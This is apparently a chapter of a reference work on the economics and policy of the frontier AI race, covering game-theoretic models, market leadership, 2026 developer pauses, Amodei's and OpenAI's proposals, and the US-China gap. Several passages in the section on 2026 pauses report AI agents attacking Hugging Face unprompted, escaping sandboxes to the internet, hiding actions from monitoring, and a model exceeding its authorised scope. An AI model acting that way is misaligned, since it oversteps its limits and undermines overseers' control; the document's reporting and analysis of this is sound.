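If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, it will continue until somebody enforces a limit, and voluntary promises will tend to break down. If it is an assurance game, it can go on for years although nobody likes it, then end quickly once the developers trust one another. An assurance game gets harder to end as more developers join. Suppose a developer benefits from slowing down only if every rival does the same, and each rival has an independent 80% chance of slowing down. The chance that all of them slow down is 51% with three rivals and 17% with eight.

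We can't tell from public statements which game the developers are in, because in both tables each developer would rather everyone slowed down than everyone raced.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the real payoffs are less favourable to racing than its supporters think. In one of their revised tables, racing alone and slowing down together are both worth 3, racing together is worth 1, and slowing down alone is worth 0. They conclude that racing no longer dominates. But racing is still never worse than slowing down in that table, and it is better if the rival races, so a developer who thinks its rival might race would still race. For their conclusion to hold, either racing alone must be worth less than slowing down together, or racing together must be worth less than slowing down alone. They raise the second possibility themselves, since human extinction could be worse than a rival's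 victory.

### How much danger would make restraint pay?

Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Whenever the best model gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern in which neither firm gains by changing its own behaviour. When the risk is high, restraint is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels of risk, either can be an equilibrium, much as in the assurance game.

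For two firms that start level with each other and with safety, keeping pace with safety forever is worth more than racing forever if:

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

Here λ is the yearly rate at which racing would cause a disaster, g is the speed of safety research as a share of a firm's top speed, and α − β is the yearly growth in each firm's profits when both race. If racing makes profits grow by 20% a year and safety research moves at half of top speed, restraint lowers growth by 10 percentage points. A firm then gains from restraint only if racing carries a disaster rate above 10% a year.

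That threshold is very high because it counts only the firms' own profits. Below it, both firms make more money by racing, even after allowing for the disaster, so they don't regret the race and better communication between them would achieve nothing. Other people bear most of the harm, so they would have to change the firms' incentives through law or liability. Developers also disagree about λ, and one that thinks the risk is 1% a year will calculate different payoffs from one that thinks it is 20%.

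### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a model to explain why a race might make developers less careful as well as faster. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

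A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the other teams get 1 − *e*, where *e* is their enmity. If *e* is 0, they don't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

The calculation is easiest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs ε/*n*. The two balance when:

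s = μ / (e × n)

Safety can't go above 1, so if the formula gives a larger number, the teams take every precaution. The paper has similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and teams that know everybody's. They give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
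| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the model, danger always falls as skill becomes more important or enmity declines. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With enmity at 0.5 and μ, the importance of skill, at 5, going from two teams to five cuts the danger from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

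Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. When everyone's capability is known, the leading team chooses safety equal to its lead divided by its enmity, so a team that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. If teams know only their own capability, each has to allow for the possibility that it is well ahead. The last row shows that knowing every team's capability can still be safer than knowing only one's own when enmity is low and skill matters little.

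These results depend on the strong assumptions that there is one race with one finish, that teams choose their level of safety once, and that precautions never help anyone win. Real developers release many models, watch what happens and respond, and some customers won't buy a product they think is unsafe. The percentages are therefore no guide to actual risk, though the effects of enmity and of a narrow lead are plausible even where these assumptions don't hold.

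The result about information is less robust. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. The models' results differ because they cover different kinds of information. A team is tempted to cut corners when it knows a rival is close behind, but it can more safely keep a promise if it knows the rival has kept its own. Evaluators could in principle check whether companies keep their promises without telling each company how strong the others' unreleased models are.

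There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that, in a simplified race against an opponent, players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and that players also responded to what their opponent had done before. This fits the version of Armstrong's model in which teams know only their own capability, where weaker teams take fewer precautions. But unlike real developers, the players had no regulators, staff or customers to answer to.

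### What could one careful developer achieve?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, when three companies race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a common rule limited the share of computing power they all spent on making models more capable, the period would last 69 months and the chance would be about 4%. The companies race because each, choosing its own speed, counts only a third of the danger that speed adds but gets the full benefit of a better chance of winning.

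If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway, so most of the benefit is lost. Extra safety research is also not an adequate substitute for a slower pace in this model. If every company had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, the chance of catastrophe would still be 54%.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the contest so that the companies in the model would choose to race at that speed. The model therefore can't show that real companies race this hard. It shows how much a common rule might achieve if they do, and why one company's restraint is a poor substitute for it.

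### Is first place worth much?

In all these models, developers race because the winner benefits. The market provides some evidence on whether this is true. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 more leaders from February 2024 to June 2026, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks.

The lead in frontier AI passed from one company to another about eight times, or once every three and a half months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the lead changed hands 17 times and describes much fiercer competition, but that figure comes from Epoch's count of leading models, and companies often replace their own. OpenAI's o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, for example, led one after another in 2025.

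Some of those changes are too small to mean much. GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 by half a point, when the uncertainty on each score was about ten points. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. Epoch's count of leaders puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, while its August table puts Fable 5 ahead by 0.8. Indexes can also disagree. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 above GPT-6 Astra, while Epoch ranked GPT-6 Astra higher. It is safer to say that two or three companies have been roughly level for much of this time than that the lead keeps changing.

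A lead this short is valuable only if customers move quickly to the best model or stay with it afterwards. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that AI products have few network effects. Unlike a social network, a chatbot mostly doesn't become more useful as more people join, so being first gives less protection against a better or cheaper rival. Arbel and Tokson cite industry commentators who say that users increasingly switch between models based on cost and convenience, though they admit there are strong arguments on both sides. OpenAI missed a revenue target, which insiders blamed largely on the weak reception of GPT-6.2. This suggests that a disappointing model can reduce revenue, though it doesn't show how many customers left.

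A developer can be profitable in second place. Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, although OpenAI's models led Epoch's index for most of that quarter. In the third quarter Anthropic had a model at or near the top, but its growth slowed and it went back to making a loss. OpenAI led for much of 2025 and made a far larger loss. A composite index may be the wrong ranking for judging whether leading is profitable, because a company can be second overall and still lead the market it depends on. Claude has been especially strong at programming, and many customers buy it for that.

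This evidence suggests that developers need to stay close to the frontier more than they need to be first, which still gives them a reason to race. If the best models improve by 14 index points a year, a developer whose models don't improve for six months falls seven points behind, and it still has to pay for computing power it ordered years ahead.

Leads are short partly because knowledge spreads. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without explaining much about how it worked. Competitors learned from the release alone that reasoning training was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek had a reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson write that knowledge also spreads when companies publish papers, train on rivals' answers, and hire rivals' researchers. In Gan's model, if every company published its discoveries immediately, nobody could get ahead and they would all slow down to the pace of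 the common rule. In practice, discoveries take months to leak, so companies still have an advantage worth competing for and a reason to keep their best work secret.

When developers compete for staff, researchers who change employer take their knowledge with them, which narrows leads. Researchers can also leave to start new competitors. Anthropic, now a leading participant in the race, was founded by researchers who left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

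Developers may also be racing for a prize that hasn't appeared yet. The first company to automate AI research might pull permanently ahead, and developers need only believe this is possible for the race to continue. If it is, seven-week leads in chatbots are a poor measure of what is at stake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a slight lead would be decisive, because dominance might require being many generations ahead. Arbel and Tokson add that rivals would start to catch up once their own models began improving themselves. Published evidence that AI self-improvement isn't yet self-sustaining supports them. But if progress speeds up, the same delay leaves a follower further behind. A seven-week delay is a gap of about two index points when models improve by 14 points a year, and about four when they improve by 29.

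### The race to the top

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also make developers more careful. His "race to the top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to spread them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some good practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

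This is a plausible mechanism, because skilled researchers are scarce and companies will pay to attract them. But the evidence is mostly Amodei's account, and he has an obvious interest in it. The mechanism should also work better for some practices than for others. Publishing a safety method is inexpensive and may attract recruits, while delaying a model by six months costs revenue and can benefit a rival that doesn't delay its own.

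Amodei concedes that a leading company can do more to get others to improve their safety practices, but also speeds up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger cited earlier as thezvi, considers this the main problem. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic races on both safety and capabilities and draws others into both races. He considers the safety practices at Anthropic's "top" badly inadequate, so he thinks the world gets more speed in exchange for too little care. He also points out that, as Amodei admits, a company can run the race to the top from second place. Recruits who want to please Anthropic may also exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them.

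In a small extension of Armstrong's model, the disagreement depends on how much a reputation for safety helps a team recover the speed it loses to precautions. With two teams, enmity and μ both at 1, and nobody's capability known, the chance of disaster is 50%. If a reputation for safety attracts enough good staff to recover 40% of the lost speed, the teams take more precautions and the risk falls to 17%. But if the company that started this trend also competes, making three teams, the risk is 44%. In this example, its arrival lowers the risk only if reputation recovers more than a third of the lost speed. Nobody has measured how much it recovers in practice.

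So even a successful race to the top might not change the pace. Amodei now wants legislation and coordination on speed, which suggests he doesn't think recruitment and reputation will be enough.

### Does talk of a race help create one?

Some critics think the idea of a race is part of the problem. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, has called the story of a race between America and China for decisive superiority a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke argue that there is a race to artificial general intelligence, but that it is between American companies, which use China as a justification. They may or may not be right about China, but their description of the companies fits the spending and the closely matched models.

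Transformer gives examples of companies benefiting from the story of a race with China. In 2017 Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun a huge state project to build general AI, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website that warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead.

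None of this proves that the people involved were insincere, and a useful argument can also be true. The stronger criticism is that talk of a race changes what other people expect. Arbel and Tokson describe a security dilemma, in which each side invests to protect itself, the other sees this as a threat and invests more, and both end up less safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that a developer or country that races may convince its rivals that restraint is hopeless.

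The effect of talk about a race depends on the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, talk changes nothing, because both sides would race anyway. In the assurance game, it can decide the outcome. If a developer thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival will slow down, it does better by slowing down too. If a year of speeches about winning the race lowers that estimate to 40%, the developer does better by racing, which gives its rival a good reason to race as well.

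## Has any developer slowed down, and did it last?

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their work more than once in 2026. The pauses that have ended lasted between 11 days and about four months, and the best models kept improving throughout.

### The record for 2026

| When | What changed | Trigger | Length | Who could verify it | Rivals meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate | Competition | Permanent so far | Anyone, since the policy is public | OpenAI led Epoch's index early in the month |
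| August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for models close to release | Attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks | Only OpenAI's account | xAI released Grok 4.6, while Anthropic paused some training too |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | Only OpenAI's account | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
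| Late September | OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November | Press reports | Google released Argon and Carbon, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 |
| November to January | Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier model | No incident; it wanted better security and alignment | At least six weeks | Only Anthropic's account | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google released three models |
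| From 30 November | Anthropic bars new frontier models from capabilities research for a time | Fear of runaway self-improvement | 14 days per model | Embedded evaluators could, if asked | OpenAI proposed limits on capability |

Unlike the other changes, the February one loosened Anthropic's policy. The company no longer has to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Leads in this industry last weeks, so the new policy will rarely require a pause.

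The August pauses followed a July test in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being asked to. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the two-week pause, and OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a standards non-profit, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary changes were a good first step, but he wanted pacing that outsiders could predict and verify instead of ad hoc decisions.

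OpenAI's 11-day training pause in September shows why verification matters. Before the pause, a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they succeeded. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. The pause was useful because OpenAI fixed those flaws before it resumed training.

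OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those three weeks, a rival considering a matching pause would have had no public sign that OpenAI's was over. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

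The shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI had planned to release it in October. Its replacement came out on 17 November (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026), so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an upgrade. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), the replacement was also the first public OpenAI model that the company rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI tightened its monitoring and filters in response.

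Google kept releasing models, although the head of Google DeepMind had voiced support for slower development. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*), the day before OpenAI resumed training, and made it generally available on 13 October. Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon followed within nine days in November, according to Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026). Logan Kilpatrick, another Google employee, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

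### What Anthropic is delaying

Anthropic has delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. It wants to make the model's weights, the parameters a thief would need to copy it, harder to steal, and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei says no security incident or suspected incident prompted the delay.

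Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security projects, on top of dozens it had already moved. Mathur adds in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that many of them come from the teams that make models more capable, and that the company has set up restricted computing clusters and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei says he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January.

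Customers can still use all current models during the delay, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). Smaller research projects also continue, and Amodei concedes that they will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Separately, Anthropic has put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse.

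Anthropic has held back a finished model for longer than this. Amodei wrote in October that the company kept Mythos from general release between February and June, and probably gave up much of a several-month lead by doing so. But a company can keep using an unreleased model in its own research, so such a delay may do little to slow the next model. The waiting period restricts that internal use. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research that aims to make future models more capable, though safety research is exempt.

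### How much time do these measures buy?

The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect of each measure with its own forecasting model. Lifland reports that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. It assumes the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Researchers can keep improving their methods with existing models, so pretraining would start later but with better methods.

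Waiting periods cause more delay because they repeat with every AI model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's latest forecasting model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. The last column shows its results, and the other columns show Lifland's medians.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
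|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one. If AI's usefulness for research doubles every four months, a 60-day-old model is 71% as useful as the newest, but only about a quarter as useful if progress speeds up and the doubling time falls to one month. A fixed wait therefore slows research more as progress accelerates, which helps explain why the delays in the table are longer for the later milestones.

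The estimates for the longer wait are generous because Lifland assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model, however small. A real law might cover only big improvements, and companies could then avoid the wait by improving their models gradually. The 14-day figures depend on Anthropic keeping its rule throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, but the company calls the rule an experiment. The medians also come from very wide ranges, and the simulations behind them rarely produced the speed-up that METR reported at Anthropic.

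In his September essay, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. If the delay grows linearly with the waiting period, Gould and Bostock's two results imply that delaying superintelligence by a year would take a wait of about six months. The initial 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposal would be too short, but he would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially, which could in principle be enough.

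None of these figures measures safety. Six weeks spent making a company's weights much harder to steal could do more for safety than two months in which the company learns nothing. The estimates help explain why Amodei and his critics disagree about the six-week delay. He calls it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost as long as the typical model spends at the top of Epoch's index, so Anthropic could lose its lead, but the delay would hardly change when dangerous capabilities arrive.

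### What Amodei wants Congress to do

In his September essay, Amodei cited AI's growing role in its own development and the Hugging Face attack as reasons to slow down. The attack had shown what badly aligned agents might do, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too weak to show the dangerous behaviour that researchers needed to study, but today's models show plenty of it.

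His plan then had three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself to the first. In Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, he turned to American law and proposed five principles:

| Principle | What companies or the government would do |
|---|---|
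| Risk assessment | Companies assess each new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and the government can block unacceptably dangerous ones |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with access like an employee's check whether a company follows its safety practices |
| A speed limit | Companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve future ones |
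| Pacing | An agency blocks models above set capability thresholds unless safety has kept up |

Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance with it to shield companies from lawsuits. This goes well beyond his earlier position. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* quotes him saying that transparency laws were the right place to start, but argues that his own timeline of one or two years to powerful AI left too little time for gradual steps.

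The fifth principle could matter more than the waiting period, but its effect depends on where the agency sets the thresholds. According to UA.News, Amodei considered limiting the computing power companies use to make models more capable, but preferred thresholds. Lifland prefers the limit on computing power. Such a limit is easier to check, because an inspector can count chips, while experts may disagree about whether a model is safe enough to pass a threshold. It also resembles the common rule in Gan's model, which greatly lengthened the race. But it would slow a company with excellent safeguards as much as a careless one.

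### OpenAI's reply

Later the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president. They want limits on how far superintelligence can exceed human abilities, because people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. The main test for the first threshold would be whether people can monitor what a model is doing.

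NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to base the thresholds largely on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, which is described at the start of this reference. A model with a loss of 3 has a perplexity of about 20, so its predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so OpenAI calls perplexity the closest thing it has to a model's IQ.

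Perplexity has a serious flaw as the main basis for a limit. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though time horizons grew 90-fold. A threshold set just beyond GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 would have stopped almost none of that progress. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also concedes that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

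Altman and Brockman don't say who would enforce the limits, and they give no numbers or dates. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning technology, concluded in *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) that their proposal is a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That fairly describes the current text, since a limit without a number can't restrain anyone. OpenAI has at least begun to publish its perplexity figures despite their commercial value, and it says its September pause had a "real competitive cost". It also says it had to make such decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards.

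### Too small, self-serving or dangerous?

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, finds the 14 days almost laughably inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a point of no return, so six 14-day waits would add 84 days. That is more generous than the AI Futures estimates of two to five weeks because he assumes that no progress happens during the waits. He thinks Anthropic should stop regardless of what its rivals do.

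Lifland welcomes most of Amodei's principles but thinks that very low risk requires many years of slowdown, and that it would be best to pause AI research as soon as possible. Both critics dispute Amodei's belief that moderate caution can make the risks very small. A few months of well-used time could be valuable if Amodei is right, but even the 60-to-90-day wait is only a small start if alignment needs a decade of work.

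The blog Tech Trenches objects instead that outsiders can't audit the delay and that it suits Anthropic. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay as a risk to investors in its prospectus of 26 October, five weeks before Amodei presented it as an example of responsible conduct. The author argues that Anthropic regularly issues warnings close to product launches and fundraising, though he admits he can't prove that anybody planned this.

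The point about verification is strong. The point about timing is weaker, because Anthropic had a launch, a filing or a listing every few weeks that autumn, so almost any date would have been close to one. The prospectus also counts in Anthropic's favour, because false statements to investors carry legal risk. For that reason, the author himself believes that something really was delayed.

Critics also accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes rules to keep out competitors. Testing and embedded evaluators would take a larger share of a newcomer's money than of Anthropic's. But the proposed law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, and followers could catch up while the leader waited to use its newest model. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real capture tends to happen slowly and in private, while the debate about AI is public.

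A draft bill that leaked in October weakens that reply. Anthropic had been promoting it privately in Congress, and Tech Trenches describes it as far milder than Amodei's essay. Only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only if the model threatened an imminent disaster, meaning damage above $1 billion or over 50 deaths and serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state rules. Anthropic soon promised to revise that part, and Amodei's essay now argues for letting states go further. A revised draft bill would be better evidence of what the company wants than either essay.

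Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, opposes the speed limit altogether. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argues that Amodei writes pages about how to align AI but nothing about how to align the officials who could switch it off. Amodei does ask for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he would still rather the government made them than the companies. Le Pogam's argument is therefore a good reason to involve courts and publish evidence. It justifies having no limit only if officials with this power are more dangerous than an uncontrolled race.

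### What binds the developers today?

On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. These measures could help catch a company that breaks its own promises, but they don't limit how fast it trains new models, and no court can enforce them.

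States have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, deal mainly with transparency, so a company can comply without slowing down. The speed limit is only an idea so far. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei named no bill text, sponsor or congressional committee for it. The three bills he endorses concern chips and are meant to hold back China.

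Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports growing calls for restrictions as the balance of power in Washington shifts after the midterm elections. But Trump has been sceptical of calls to slow down, and a new federal law needs either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Lifland calls a waiting period that starts in January 2027 a generous assumption, and Congress seems very unlikely to meet that date. A binding limit later in 2027 would probably require Trump to change his mind, perhaps after a serious accident.

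### A race with interruptions

By this reference's test, the race is continuing. No binding limit is in force, spending is still rising, and three companies remain close in capability. After the November releases, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Gemini 4 Neon 61, according to Jagran Josh. OpenAI's September model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 57 on a slightly different version of the index, so OpenAI gained about four or five points by November, even though it paused for 11 days and abandoned a release in between.

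The interruptions have nonetheless changed. OpenAI stopped after its agents escaped and resumed once it had repaired its defences. Anthropic delayed a training run without an incident prompting it, and its revised policy probably didn't require the delay. That is closer to deliberate pacing, though it is only one company's decision about one training run.

Anthropic will face a harder test in January, when it must decide whether its security and alignment are good enough. OpenAI or Google may have overtaken it by then. If Anthropic extends the delay after losing its lead, and lets its embedded evaluators confirm the dates, its rivals will have better evidence of restraint than any they saw in 2026.

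## Does rivalry between the United States and China rule out a slowdown?

An American law could slow down Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together, but it wouldn't bind developers in China. The argument that this rules out a slowdown has three steps:

1. If the United States slowed down, China would not.
2. China would then take the lead.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of moving fast.

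David Sacks, President Trump's former "AI czar", makes the same argument when he says that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*). Amodei wants to slow down but accepts part of the argument. He writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead (quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). How much slowing the argument rules out therefore depends on how large the lead is and how fast it would shrink.

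### How far behind is China?

The estimates below come from Epoch AI, from a joint American and British government assessment described in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, and from press reports in Tom's Hardware (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*) and Hindustan Times (*China increasingly depends on copying American AI*).

| Comparison | Lag | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and American models overall, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |
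| Best open and closed models overall, since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3 and American models on cyber tasks | about 6 months | CFR |
| GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6–7 months | Tom's Hardware, citing Epoch |
| Chinese and American models overall, researchers' estimates | 3–6 months | Hindustan Times |

Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, can reasonably represent Chinese models in 2026, because Kimi K3 was probably both the most capable Chinese model and the best open one. Openness therefore explains little of the difference between the seven-month and four-month figures. The period covered probably matters more, since the seven-month average goes back to 2023 and includes a gap of 14 months.

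The size of the gap also depends on how it is measured. According to Epoch AI, open models trailed by 8 index points on average. At 14 points a year, that is about seven months of progress, but Epoch finds a gap of four months when it compares dates. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that such differences arise because developers release models every few months and progress comes in jumps. Suppose American models score 150 in January and 160 in July, and a Chinese model scores 155 in August. The Chinese model is one month behind the nearest American model that scored higher and seven months behind the nearest that scored lower. A line drawn through the American scores puts it about four months behind.

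A lag on cyber tasks may differ from the overall lag, because developers put more effort into some skills than others. Release dates can also understate the American lead, because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds two months to the lead for this reason.

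### Would China take the lead?

In December 2026 ChinaTalk published an analysis of how an American slowdown would affect Chinese AI. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American models.

The second figure is based on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that Chinese developers recover 6.5 of those months through distillation (training a model on another model's answers). ChinaTalk thinks the true gain is somewhat larger, because followers can also buy older training data cheaply, copy proven methods and sometimes steal secrets. It calls this "drafting", after cyclists who ride in a leader's slipstream.

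The analysis considers two kinds of American restraint. The first limits what developers can use, such as computing power or AI models that do AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to erase a sizable part of the American lead but probably not all of it, because capability rises with the logarithm of compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in an earlier example, halving the American developers' compute sets them back by three months, and cutting it by three-quarters sets them back by six.

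Those losses happen once, whereas a rule that keeps American progress slow would let China gain continuously. The table below shows a separate calculation of how long China would take to catch up if its own pace didn't change. The middle column starts from today's lag. The last column assumes that drafting stops helping, so China has to make up the full 13 months through its own research.

| Pace of American progress | Time for China to draw level, with drafting | Without drafting |
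|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 7 months | 13 months |
| Half of today's | 14 months | 26 months |
| Three-quarters of today's | 28 months | 52 months |

The actual lead is probably between the estimates in the two columns, since Chinese developers could still learn from existing American models but would have fewer new ones to learn from. The waiting period that Amodei proposes would fit within the lead in either column, because Lifland expects it to delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by only about 3.5 to 5 months. But Lifland thinks that making the risk very low would require many years of slowdown, which is far longer than any estimate of the lead.

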